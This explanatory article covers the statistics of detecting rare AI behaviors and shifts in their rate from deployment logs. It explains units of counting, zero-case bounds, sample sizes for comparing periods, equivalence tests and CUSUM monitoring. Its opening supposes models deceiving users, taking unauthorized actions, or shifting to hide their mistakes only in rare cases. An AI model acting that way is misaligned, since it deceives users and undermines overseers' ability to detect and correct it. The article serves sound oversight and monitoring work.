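# Statistical limits on detecting shifts in rare AI behaviors from deployment logs

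## What deployment logs record and what counts as a shift

A deployment log is an operator's record of how an AI system is used after release. An entry usually contains the user's message, the system's response and some metadata. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chat histories donated by users of OpenAI's chatbot, lists the metadata in an exported history as the conversation ID, message ID, creation time, model used and content type. Operators and outside researchers search such logs for unwanted behavior, such as deceiving a user or taking an unauthorized action. Some of this behavior may occur only once in a million uses. At that frequency, the counts vary so much by chance that it is hard to tell whether the behavior has become more common.

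A deployed system's behavior might change for several reasons. A developer can update the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or its system prompt (the standing instructions that go to the model with every query). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) mentions occasional updates of both kinds, as well as the replacement of one model by another. A system that keeps learning after release, or that stores memories of earlier sessions, could change without an update. The worry for AI safety is that a model's dispositions could change in a way that leaves its ordinary answers the same and affects only rare decisions, such as whether to hide a mistake when hiding it would work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study from OpenAI, includes categories of more ordinary misbehavior whose frequency in real use changed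 by a factor of at least 1.5.

### The unit of counting

An interaction is the unit the analyst counts, which may be a message, a conversation, or an agent transcript (the full record of a task that a model carries out over many steps). The behavior rate is the share of interactions in which a defined behavior occurs. The numerator and denominator both depend on the unit, so a rate of "one in a million" means little unless the unit is stated.

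Conversations differ greatly in length. *Bowling with ChatGPT* compares datasets of chat logs in which the average conversation has 1.7, 2.6 and 6.0 turns, where a turn is one request and its response. The spread within each dataset is wider than the average, so a minority of long conversations holds a large share of the turns. If one turn in a million shows some behavior, and no conversation shows it twice, then between 1.7 and 6 conversations in a million show it, depending on the dataset. Some raw logs don't group turns into conversations. The chatbot service behind *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of ChatGPT logs, stored single turns, and the researchers reconstructed the conversations afterwards by matching the earlier text included in each request.

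How an analyst draws a sample matters as much, because the same log can yield different rates. Suppose a log contains 900,000 conversations with two user messages each and 100,000 with fifty, and a behavior occurs once in each of ten long conversations. The rate is 10 per million conversations, or about 1.5 per million messages, since the log has 6.8 million messages. An analyst who picks one message at random from each conversation has only a one-in-fifty chance of picking the message with the behavior in each of those ten, and should expect to find 0.2 cases in the million messages read.

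Published studies differ in whether they sample conversations or messages. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations and then took one message from each. For its later Signals data, a regular release of usage statistics, OpenAI instead sampled evenly across messages, and acknowledged that this changed some of the reported shares. The same methodology page describes the sample as 100,000 "conversations" a month, which shows how easily the two units are confused. *Clio* (2024), which describes a tool Anthropic uses to study conversations with its model Claude, reports two procedures. In one, analysts sampled outputs and kept the latest from each conversation, which gives long conversations a better chance of selection. In the other, they sampled conversations directly.

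Labeling whole conversations can also hide rare behaviors. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is separate from the earlier paper with a similar title, covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its classifier labels the intent of each user message, then gives the conversation the label that most of its messages have. This is a sensible way to identify a conversation's purpose, but it would miss nearly every case of a rare behavior. For example, a conversation with one deceptive reply and ten honest ones would be labeled honest.

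A single transcript covers the most activity when it records an agent's work. If each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of some behavior, and a task takes 200 steps, then about 200 transcripts in a million contain it. Such work is no longer marginal. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* reported that work through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made up 99.8% of weekly output tokens across the company. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) Counting messages captures little of this activity.

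### Counting rare events

Suppose that each of *n* interactions shows the behavior with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of cases *K* then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

When *p* is tiny and *n* is large, a simpler formula, the Poisson distribution, gives almost the same answers:

P(*K* = *k*) ≈ e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!, with λ = *n* × *p*

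The expected count, λ, is the behavior rate times the number of interactions. If the behavior rate is one per million and the log holds 1 million interactions, λ is 1. The chance that the log contains no cases is 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one case is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%, so the log has about a 63% chance of containing the behavior at least once.

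The Poisson formula depends on the number of interactions and the behavior rate only through their product, λ, which is the expected count. A hundred million interactions at a rate of one per million give practically the same distribution of counts as 10,000 interactions at one per hundred, because λ is 100 in both cases. The standard deviation of the count, its typical distance from λ, is the square root of λ. When λ is 100, the standard deviation is 10, or a tenth of the expected count, but when λ is 1, it is as large as the expected count. Even a very large log therefore gives little information about a behavior whose expected count is small.

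Treating cases as independent simplifies the calculation, but real cases can cluster. One user who repeats the same odd request forty times can produce forty cases, so real counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. The figures here are therefore close to a best case.

### Detecting a shift and ruling one out

A shift is a change in the behavior rate between two periods, whether sudden or gradual. The baseline is the earlier period, or a fixed rate, that the analyst compares later data against. The rate ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one, so it is 2 when the rate doubles. The analyst needs a rule for when to raise an alert that a shift has occurred, and can judge that rule by two probabilities. The false alarm probability is the probability that the rule raises an alert when the rate has not changed. Power is the probability that the rule detects a shift of a stated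 size.

Suppose the baseline is one case per million interactions and, for simplicity, that the analyst knows this rate exactly. The table gives the chances of different counts in the next million interactions.

| Cases found | Rate still 1 per million | Rate now 2 per million | Rate now 10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 13.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 27.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 or 3 | 24.5% | 45.1% | 1.0% |
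| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14.3% | 99.0% |

An analyst who raises an alert at two cases will have a false alarm 26% of the time, too often for anyone to take the alerts seriously. Waiting for four cases cuts false alarms to about 2%, but the power to detect a doubling falls to 14%, while the power to detect a tenfold rise is still 99%. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the analyst needs a larger expected count, and there are formulas for how large it must be.

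Suppose the count is two and the rule raises no alarm. The analyst has failed to detect a doubling of the rate but has not ruled one out, because the rule misses a doubling 86% of the time. The same result is good evidence against a tenfold rise, which would almost always have produced four or more cases. An analyst can only rule out shifts of at least some stated size, and doing so takes a test with high power against that size. No finite log can rule out every shift, because some rate ratios will always be too close to 1 to distinguish from no change. A report of no drift is therefore incomplete unless it gives the size of drift that the analyst would have detected.

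### Four questions that a log may or may not answer

People who ask whether a system has drifted may be asking any of four questions, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

A single confirmed case is enough to show that a behavior has occurred, whether the analyst found it through a user's complaint, a targeted search or a random sample. No number of clean interactions can prove that the behavior has never occurred.

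To estimate how often a behavior occurs, an analyst needs the number of cases, the number of interactions examined, and a sample that represents the traffic. A single case is weak evidence of the rate. A sample of one million interactions has a 9% chance of containing exactly one case if the true rate is one per ten million, and a 15% chance if the rate is thirty times higher, at three per million.

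Detecting a shift requires comparing two rates, each usually uncertain, over periods in which the unit, the definition of the behavior and the logging stayed the same. Logging often changes. Chatterji and colleagues used a table whose sampling rate had varied over time, and adjusted their weights to compensate. They also excluded users without accounts, because the dataset included those users' messages only from March 2025 on. Analysts who ignore such changes could mistake a change in logging for a shift in behavior.

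A change in a behavior's rate does not show that the model has changed, because users can change instead. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that work-related messages fell from 47% of consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. If a behavior occurred in one work-related message per million and nowhere else, and the model's dispositions stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen by about two fifths, from 0.47 to 0.27 per million messages. The number of cases would still have risen, from about 213 to 716 a day, because total traffic grew so much.

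A model can also change without the logs changing, if it becomes more likely to do something in a situation that almost never comes up. Holding the situations fixed tests the model more directly. The OpenAI study of simulated deployment does this through replay, in which a new model writes the next response to the opening of a logged conversation. Differences between two models on the same openings cannot come from a change in what users asked, though with rare behaviors they can still come from chance.

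### How much traffic there is, and how much of it anyone judges

The complete log of a large service would be expected to contain many cases of even a rare behavior. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, give an exact count of 2,627 million messages a day from users on ChatGPT's consumer plans, averaged over the week to June 26, 2025. A behavior that follows one message in a million would occur about 2,600 times a day, with a standard deviation of about 51. If someone could identify every case without error, a 10% rise would show up within a day as an excess of five standard deviations, and a doubling would be clear within an hour.

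Traffic is very likely higher now, although more recent announcements give the number of users instead of messages. In November 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, up from 1 billion sixty days earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week. At the same number of messages per user, 1.2 billion people would send about 4.4 billion a day, and a one-per-million behavior would occur about 4,400 times a day. This is an extrapolation, and the number of messages per user may well have changed since July 2025.

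Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports volume in tokens instead, at about 22 billion a minute through the interfaces that sell its models to other companies. The expected count of a rare behavior then depends on how many tokens an interaction uses. At 1,000 tokens each, there would be about 32 billion interactions a day, and a behavior that occurs once per million interactions would occur about 32,000 times a day. At 100,000 tokens each, which is plausible for agents, there would be about 317 million interactions and 317 occurrences a day.

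An event in the log counts only if a judge, which may be a classifier, a language model or a person, labels the interaction as showing the behavior. Judges make mistakes, and these matter a great deal when true cases are this rare. Judging also costs money and raises privacy concerns, so analysts often judge only a sample. OpenAI states in its Signals documentation that automated classifiers label 100,000 consumer messages a month. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the release dated October 26, 2026, still relies on a sample of messages and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex. Signals describes how people use ChatGPT and is separate from OpenAI's safety monitoring, but it is a fair illustration of what a sizable sample can do.

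At the traffic of June 2025, a sample of 100,000 messages a month would include about one message in 790,000. A one-per-million behavior would occur roughly 79,000 times in that month's log, but the expected count in the sample would be 0.1. The sample would contain no case in nine months out of ten, or in about eight out of ten if the rate doubled. Outsiders who have only the published tables would see even less, because OpenAI adds random noise to protect individual messages and rounds the shares to three decimal places. Leaving the noise aside, a behavior would have to reach 500 per million messages before its rounded share appeared as nonzero.

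## How many interactions are needed to see or compare rare behaviors

The number of interactions needed depends on the claim an analyst wants to make. About 3 million interactions with no cases of a behavior are enough to conclude that its rate is below one per million. Detecting a doubling of a one-per-million rate takes about eight times as many interactions in each of two periods, and detecting a 10% rise takes over five hundred times as many. These figures are close to a best case because they assume that the judge labels every interaction correctly and that interactions are independent. They apply to messages, conversations or agent transcripts, as long as the behavior rate and the log size use the same unit.

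### Zero cases and the rule of three

Suppose an analyst judges *n* interactions and finds no case of the behavior. The rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would probably have produced at least one case. To turn this into a bound, the analyst looks for the rate *p* at which a log of this size would have only a 5% chance of containing no cases:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

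*p* ≈ 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To put a rate below one per million with 95% confidence, the analyst can use the rule of three, which requires 3 divided by 0.000001, or 3 million interactions with no case. Other confidence levels change only the numerator, which is 2.3 for a 90% bound and 4.6 for a 99% bound.

The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had performed a series of operations without a particular complication. The 95% means that if the true rate is 3/*n* or higher, the chance of a log with no cases is at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*, which would also depend on what the analyst believed beforehand.

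The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, and using it as one can make a behavior look more common than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety work, describes this problem with side effects that nobody saw in a drug's trials and that came to light only after the drug went on sale. Regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to assign these side effects a frequency. That frequency can be higher than the real one because it reflects the size of the trial more than the risk. Similarly, a log of 300,000 interactions with no cases gives a bound of ten per million whether the true rate is five per million or zero.

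Three million interactions are enough only if none of them shows the behavior. Even if the true rate is one per two million, half the target, there is a 78% chance of at least one case. The analyst can then judge more interactions. A 95% upper bound of one per million takes 4.7 million interactions in total with one case and 10.5 million with five. It is best to choose the size in advance, because extending a log until the bound looks good enough lowers the actual confidence below 95%.

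A log with no cases is also weaker evidence for deciding between two low rates. Three million interactions have a 5% chance of containing no cases if the rate is one per million, and a 22% chance if the rate is half that. Finding none therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of only about 4.5. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. If a benchmark of 520 prompts produces no harmful response, the evidence favors a rate of one per 2,000 prompts over one per 1,000 by a factor of 1.3. Kaur also calculates that 100,000 prompts with no harmful response favor half the original rate by less than a factor of two if the original rate is below about 14 per million. That limit comes from the benchmark's assumed size. Deployment logs can be thousands of times larger, which is the main statistical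 reason to use them.

When researchers test several event rates, a lack of events at the lowest rates can look on a graph like an effect that fades as events become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), an experiment on how models respond to rare tool failures, ran at most 50 trials in each cell (one combination of conditions) at its lowest failure rates. At a failure rate of one per 1,000 trials, a cell of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no failures. All 90 cells at the three lowest rates contained none, so they gave no information about how a model responds to a failure. The paper recommends checking the number of events behind each point on a graph.

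*SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that judges a sample of records to estimate how many in the whole collection match a description. When none of the *n* sampled records match, the service returns an estimate of zero with an upper limit of 2.303/*n*, the 90% version of the rule of three, but it never sets that limit below 1%. This floor is reasonable for ordinary searches, but an analyst who judged a million interactions and found no match would learn only that the rate was below 10,000 per million.

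### Intervals when there are some cases

The same reasoning gives a 95% interval for the expected count when the log contains one or more cases. If the analyst finds *k* cases, the lower limit is the expected count at which *k* or more cases would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the expected count at which *k* or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both limits by the number of interactions gives a 95% interval for the behavior rate.

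*Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (Porter, 2025) compares this method, which the statistician Garwood introduced, with its main rivals and recommends it. The method is exact in that it uses the Poisson distribution itself and its intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but they are often wider than necessary. Some rival methods give shorter intervals, but Porter shows that they can behave oddly. With one, raising the confidence level can lower the upper limit.

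Most statistical software can compute the limits from the chi-square distribution. The lower limit is half the 2.5% point of the distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point with 2*k* + 2 degrees of freedom. When *k* is zero, the lower limit is zero.

| Cases found | 95% interval for the expected count | 95% upper bound alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 3.00 |
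| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 10.51 |
| 20 | 12.22 to 30.89 | 29.06 |

The first row has two different upper limits because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the one-sided bound allows the full 5% on one side. The rule of three gives a one-sided bound.

For a log of 1 million interactions, the numbers in the table are rates per million. For a larger log, dividing them by the log's size in millions gives the rates per million. Five cases in 5 million interactions, for example, give an estimate of one per million with an interval from 0.32 to 2.33, so the true rate could be a third of the estimate or more than double it. Twenty cases in 20 million give the same estimate with an interval from 0.61 to 1.54. Even with 100 cases, the interval extends about 20% on either side of the estimate.

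Researchers who can generate their own data often choose the sample size based on the expected count. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding examples of rare model behavior, needed accurate rates for behaviors as rare as one response in 100,000. It sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, which gives an expected count of 500 at that rate, with a standard deviation of about 4.5% of the count. This was feasible because it used a very small model and cut off each response at 50 tokens. It also defined each behavior as a text pattern that a program can check, so its labels are close to the perfect labels assumed here. For a behavior ten times rarer, at one per million, 50 million responses would produce about 50 cases, and the interval for the rate would run from about 0.74 to 1.32 per million.

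To detect a shift between two periods, an analyst needs to test the difference itself, because checking whether the periods' separate intervals overlap can miss real shifts. For example, if two equal periods contain 20 and 38 cases, the intervals are 12.2 to 30.9 and 26.9 to 52.2, which overlap. But if the rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur less than 3% of the time.

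### The sample size for comparing two periods

Suppose the baseline and the later period contain the same number of interactions. If the expected count in the baseline is λ and the rate ratio is *r*, the expected count in the later period is *r* × λ. The analyst compares the two periods by subtracting the baseline count from the later count.

On average, the difference is (*r* − 1) × λ. Each count's variance (the square of its standard deviation) equals its expected count, and the variances of independent counts add, so the variance of the difference is (1 + *r*) × λ. With enough cases, the difference approximately follows a normal distribution.

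The test raises an alert when the difference is more than *z*_α standard deviations from zero. For a two-sided false alarm probability of 5%, which covers both rises and falls, *z*_α is 1.96. To have 80% power, the average difference must lie a further *z*_β standard deviations beyond that threshold, and *z*_β is 0.84. This gives the requirement

(*r* − 1) × λ = (*z*_α + *z*_β) × √((1 + *r*) × λ)

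Squaring both sides and solving for λ gives

λ = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × (1 + *r*) / (*r* − 1)²

The first factor is about 7.85, so for a doubling, λ is 7.85 × 3 / 1, or about 23.5. The baseline therefore needs about 23.5 expected cases, which takes about 23.5 million interactions if the rate is one per million.

Medical researchers have long used this formula. *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* expresses it as the years of follow-up needed for each group of patients, and multiplying those years by the baseline rate gives the version above. McGill University's *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates* reproduces a table from a 1991 handbook on field trials against tropical diseases. The handbook's expected baseline counts are 1,646 for a 10% rise, 23.5 for a doubling and 1.1 for a tenfold rise, which match the table below apart from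 rounding. The times in the table below are for one period, at three numbers of judged interactions a day.

| Rate ratio | Expected baseline cases | Interactions per period at one per million | Time at 10,000 a day | Time at 1 million a day | Time at 1 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,648 | 1.65 billion | 451 years | 4.5 years | 40 hours |
| 1.2 | 432 | 432 million | 118 years | 14 months | 10 hours |
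| 1.5 | 78 | 78 million | 21 years | 78 days | 1.9 hours |
| 2 | 23.5 | 23.5 million | 6.4 years | 24 days | 34 minutes |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.8 million | 2.1 years | 8 days | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.9 million | 10 months | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 million | 3.5 months | 1 day | 1.5 minutes |

Because λ depends on the square of *r* − 1, halving a small change roughly quadruples the number of interactions needed to detect it. The number needed is also inversely proportional to the baseline rate. If the behavior occurs once in 100,000 interactions instead of once in a million, every number of interactions and every time in the table falls to a tenth. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the number needed by about a third, to 31.5 million interactions per period for a doubling from one in a million.

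Detecting that a behavior's rate has halved from one per million interactions to one per two million takes about 47 million interactions per period. This is twice as many as detecting a doubling from the same baseline, because the later period contains fewer cases. The difference matters when a developer wants to show that a fix has worked.

The times depend on how many interactions someone judges, not on total traffic. At 100,000 messages a month, OpenAI's Signals sample would take almost 20 years to reach 23.5 million for each period. All these figures assume that the analyst runs the test once, at the end of the later period. Checking every day would create more chances for a false alarm.

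A long baseline can cut the wait to detect a doubling by about half. Part of the 23.5 million is needed because the baseline rate is itself uncertain. If the operator has years of logs from an unchanged system and so knows that the rate is one per million, about 12 million later interactions are enough. The operator would expect 12 cases at that rate and raise an alert at 20 or more. This rule gives a false alarm 2% of the time and detects a doubling 82% of the time. Even a perfectly known baseline can't shorten the wait further, because the later count still varies by chance.

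### When the counts are small

The formula relies on a normal distribution, which approximates small counts poorly. Suppose the baseline has no cases and the later period has four. The difference is 4, and its estimated standard deviation is the square root of the total count, which is 2. Their ratio is 2.0, just above the 1.96 threshold, so the normal test raises an alert. But if the rate has not changed, each case is equally likely to fall in either period. All four will then fall in the later period with probability 1/16, or about 6%, and in the same period with probability 12.5%. Both probabilities exceed 5%, so a test with a 5% false alarm probability should not raise an alert here.

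The exact conditional binomial test avoids the problem. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) proves the result behind it. If two independent Poisson processes have the same rate, then given the total number of events, the number in one period follows a binomial distribution. Each event's probability of falling in that period is the period's share of the total time or, in a log, of the total interactions, so it is one half when the periods are equal. This distribution doesn't depend on the behavior's rate, so the analyst can run the test without knowing it.

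The test calculates the probability that at least as many cases as observed would fall in the later period if each case were equally likely to fall in either period. To keep the two-sided false alarm probability within 5%, the analyst signals a rise only if this probability is at most 2.5%. The table gives the smallest number of cases in the later period that meets this threshold.

| Cases in the baseline | Smallest later count that signals a rise |
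|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 |

If the baseline period has no cases, five cases in the later period are not enough to show an increase, because all five would fall there 1/32 of the time (about 3.1%) even if the rate had not changed. Six are enough, since that would happen only 1/64 of the time (about 1.6%).

Suppose the rate of a behavior rises tenfold, from one to ten per million interactions, and each period has 1.09 million interactions. The expected counts are 1.09 and 10.9, or about 12 in total, and each case has a 10/11 chance of being in the later period. When the total is exactly 12, the test detects a rise if no more than two cases are in the baseline, which happens 91% of the time. When the total is 8, all eight must be in the later period, which happens 47% of the time. Averaging over all possible totals gives 80% power.

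This is close to the formula's figure of 1.07 million, but the agreement is partly luck. StatTools, a collection of statistical calculators and tables, compares the exact test with two other methods for a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm probability and 80% power. For a tenfold rise, StatTools gives an expected baseline count of 0.91 for the exact test and 0.42 for a different normal approximation by the statistician Whitehead. An analyst using the second figure would collect less than half the interactions that the exact test requires. For a doubling, the two figures are 19.6 and 17.2, and StatTools treats the gap as trivial once the sample size exceeds 100. The exact test makes sense whenever either period has fewer than a few dozen cases, and it is also suitable for larger counts.

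The exact test is conservative when counts are small. In the tenfold example, its actual false alarm probability is below 0.1%, far under the permitted 5%, because two periods at one per million rarely contain six cases between them. Less strict tests allow a probability closer to 5%, so they need less data. StatTools also tabulates one of these, the E-test, which is based on the difference between the two rates. For a tenfold rise, it lowers the required expected baseline count from 0.91 to 0.73.

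Uncertainty about the baseline greatly reduces power at this scale. In the earlier example with a known baseline, 1 million interactions gave a 99% chance of detecting a tenfold rise. If the analyst has to estimate the baseline from another million interactions, that chance falls to about 75% with the exact test.

### Ruling out a shift

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that nothing has changed, because the sample may have been too small to detect a change. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a clinical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers' own calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers were looking for. When it found no significant difference, they concluded that the treatments were equally effective,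 even though the confidence interval included a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

With only 1 million interactions per period and a baseline rate of one per million, the exact test has less than a 1% chance of detecting a doubling. An operator who wanted to report no significant drift could therefore do so by judging fewer interactions. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to replication projects that count two non-significant results as a successful replication, since researchers can nearly always get such results by keeping their samples small.

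Equivalence testing removes this reward for small samples by requiring evidence that any change is small. The analyst chooses the smallest change that would matter, then tests the hypothesis that the change is at least that large. The analyst can claim that the change is smaller only if the test rejects this hypothesis. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains the procedure as two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of at least the chosen size and one to rule out a fall of at least that size. If each test uses a 5% error probability, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between a fall and a rise of the chosen size.

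Suppose the baseline has 3 cases and the later period has 4, from equal numbers of interactions. The difference is not statistically significant, but the exact 90% interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.29 to 6.8, so the rate may have fallen by two thirds or risen sixfold. With 26 cases in each period, the interval is about 0.63 to 1.58, which rules out both a doubling and a halving.

With very large counts, an analyst can detect a shift and rule out a larger one from the same data. If the counts are 40,000 and 41,000, the 90% interval for the rate ratio runs from about 1.01 to 1.04, so the rate has risen, but by much less than 10%. This interval is more useful to an operator than a report that the difference is significant.

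The number of interactions for ruling out a rise follows from the logarithm of the observed rate ratio. For two independent counts, its variance is approximately the sum of their reciprocals. If nothing has changed and each period has an expected count of λ, the variance is 2/λ. The analyst wants to exclude a rate ratio of *R* or more with a one-sided error probability of 5%, for which *z* is 1.645, and to succeed 80% of the time. This requires

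ln *R* = (1.645 + 0.84) × √(2/λ)

and therefore

λ = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (ln *R*)² ≈ 12.4 / (ln *R*)²

For a doubling, ln *R* is 0.693 and λ is about 26, so at a rate of one per million, the analyst needs about 26 million interactions per period. Ruling out a 50% rise takes 75 million per period, and ruling out a 10% rise takes about 1.4 billion.

Medical trials use the same calculation to show that one treatment is not much worse than another. *Safety of discontinuing cotrimoxazole prophylaxis among HIV infected adults on anti-retroviral therapy* describes a trial in Uganda that tested whether patients could safely stop taking a preventive antibiotic. Its designers wanted to rule out a 25% rise in the rate of infections and other events that the drug prevents, with a one-sided error probability of 5% and 80% power if the true rates were equal. They calculated that they needed 494 events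 across both groups. The formula above gives about 248 per group, or about 497 in total.

Ruling out a rise therefore takes about as many interactions as detecting one of the same size. For small changes it takes slightly fewer, because the test is one-sided. Ruling out a fall as well takes more. Showing that the rate has neither doubled nor halved takes about 36 million interactions per period, and showing that it has not moved by a factor of 1.1 in either direction takes about 1.9 billion.

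These figures assume that the true rate has not changed. If it has risen slightly, excluding a larger rise is much harder because the true value is closer to the limit. For example, if the rate has risen by 5%, excluding a 10% rise takes about 5.6 billion interactions per period, four times as many as when the rate has not changed.

If the baseline contains no cases, no amount of later data can set an upper limit on the rate ratio, since the baseline rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. Two periods of 3 million interactions with no cases would each put the rate below one per million, but they are compatible with a 50-fold rise from one per 100 million to one per two million. The operator can still put an upper limit on the current rate. For a behavior that causes serious harm each time it occurs, that limit may be more useful than a comparison, and it takes far fewer interactions to establish.

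## Continuous monitoring, repeated tests and slow drift

The sample sizes for comparing two periods apply to a single test at a time chosen in advance. But in a deployed system, interactions arrive every day, nobody knows when a shift will occur, and an alert is most useful soon after the shift. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. The analyst updates a running measure of the evidence for a shift after each batch of judged interactions and raises an alert when the measure crosses a threshold.

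As in a single test, choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against missed shifts, but in continuous monitoring a stricter threshold also delays the alert. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes how the wish to detect changes quickly makes a procedure "trigger-happy", while too much caution causes long delays. In a simulation by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a small shift occurs after 500 observations. With one threshold, the procedure raises an alert 60 observations after the shift. Halving the threshold would make it react sooner, but in this run it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

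### The CUSUM procedure

The oldest method, the Shewhart chart, came from factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. It raises an alert when a single batch has an extreme count. Because it ignores earlier batches, it is slow to detect a modest rise that lasts for months. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across batches.

Suppose a batch has an expected count of *b* at the baseline rate, and the analyst wants to detect a rate ratio of *r*. If the batch contains *x* cases, the Poisson formula gives the probability of that count at each rate. Dividing the probability at the raised rate by the probability at the baseline rate cancels the factorials and leaves

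*r*^*x* × e^(−(*r* − 1)*b*)

The logarithm of this quantity is the log-likelihood ratio:

*x* ln *r* − (*r* − 1)*b*

It is positive when the count fits the raised rate better and negative when it fits the baseline better. The log-likelihood ratios of independent batches add up, so the analyst can keep a running sum *S*:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* ln *r* − (*r* − 1)*b*)

The analyst resets the sum *S* to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alert when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative sum, which a later shift would have to cancel before *S* could reach *h*. The reset also lets the analyst test for a shift without knowing its date, because *S* always equals the evidence for a shift at whichever past date fits the data best.

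In *Poisson-FOCuS*, Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022) build on this version of CUSUM for counts, which dates from 1985, to detect gamma-ray bursts with small satellites. They prove that for any window of fixed length, some value of *r* lets CUSUM detect every burst that counting events in the window would detect at the same significance level.

In this invented example, each batch has 5 million interactions and the baseline rate is one per million, so *b* is 5. To look for a doubling, the analyst adds 0.693*x* − 5 after each batch, which is positive when the batch has eight or more cases. The threshold is 6.9, and the rate doubles after the fourth batch.

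| Batch | Cases | Amount added | *S* after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.53 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | +1.24 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 12 | +3.32 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 7 | −0.15 | 4.41 |
| 8 | 11 | +2.62 | 7.03, alert |

The alert comes 20 million interactions after the shift. A Shewhart chart that raises a false alarm about once in 1,400 batches would need 14 cases in one batch to alert, so it would not yet have detected this shift. The chart takes about 37 million interactions on average to detect a doubling.

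### False alarms and the shortest possible delay

A monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so a single false alarm probability does not describe it well. Statisticians instead use the average run length to false alarm, the average number of observations before an alert when the rate has not changed. With a threshold of *h*, CUSUM has an average run length of at least e^*h* batches. For *h* = 6.9 this lower bound is about 1,000 batches, or 5 billion interactions in the example. At a million judged interactions a day, the operator would wait almost 14 years or more on average for a false alarm.

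The guarantee is stated in updates, so it looks much weaker if the analyst updates the sum after every interaction, because it then guarantees only 1,000 interactions. The true figure hardly depends on the batch size, and an exact calculation for continuous updating gives about 4 billion interactions.

Among procedures with the same average run length, the best has the shortest detection delay. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) points out that no procedure has the shortest average delay for every possible date of the shift. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore compared procedures by their worst-case delay, the longest average delay over all possible dates of the shift and all possible data before it. He proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the minimum as the required average run length grows. Moustakides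 (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM attains the minimum at finite average run lengths as well. Both results assume independent observations and known rates before and after the shift.

The approximate delay follows from the average movement of *S*. Over a stretch of data with one expected baseline case, the average change in the sum before a shift is ln *r* − (*r* − 1), which is always negative. For a doubling it is −0.31. After the shift the stretch contains *r* cases on average instead of one, so the average change becomes *r* ln *r* − (*r* − 1), which is always positive. For a doubling it is 0.39. To climb from zero to *h* at that speed takes

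*h* / (*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1) expected baseline cases

The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Poisson distributions, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish them. Xie and colleagues report the general result that, as false alarms become rarer, no procedure can have an average delay much below the logarithm of the average run length, divided by this divergence. CUSUM attains that limit.

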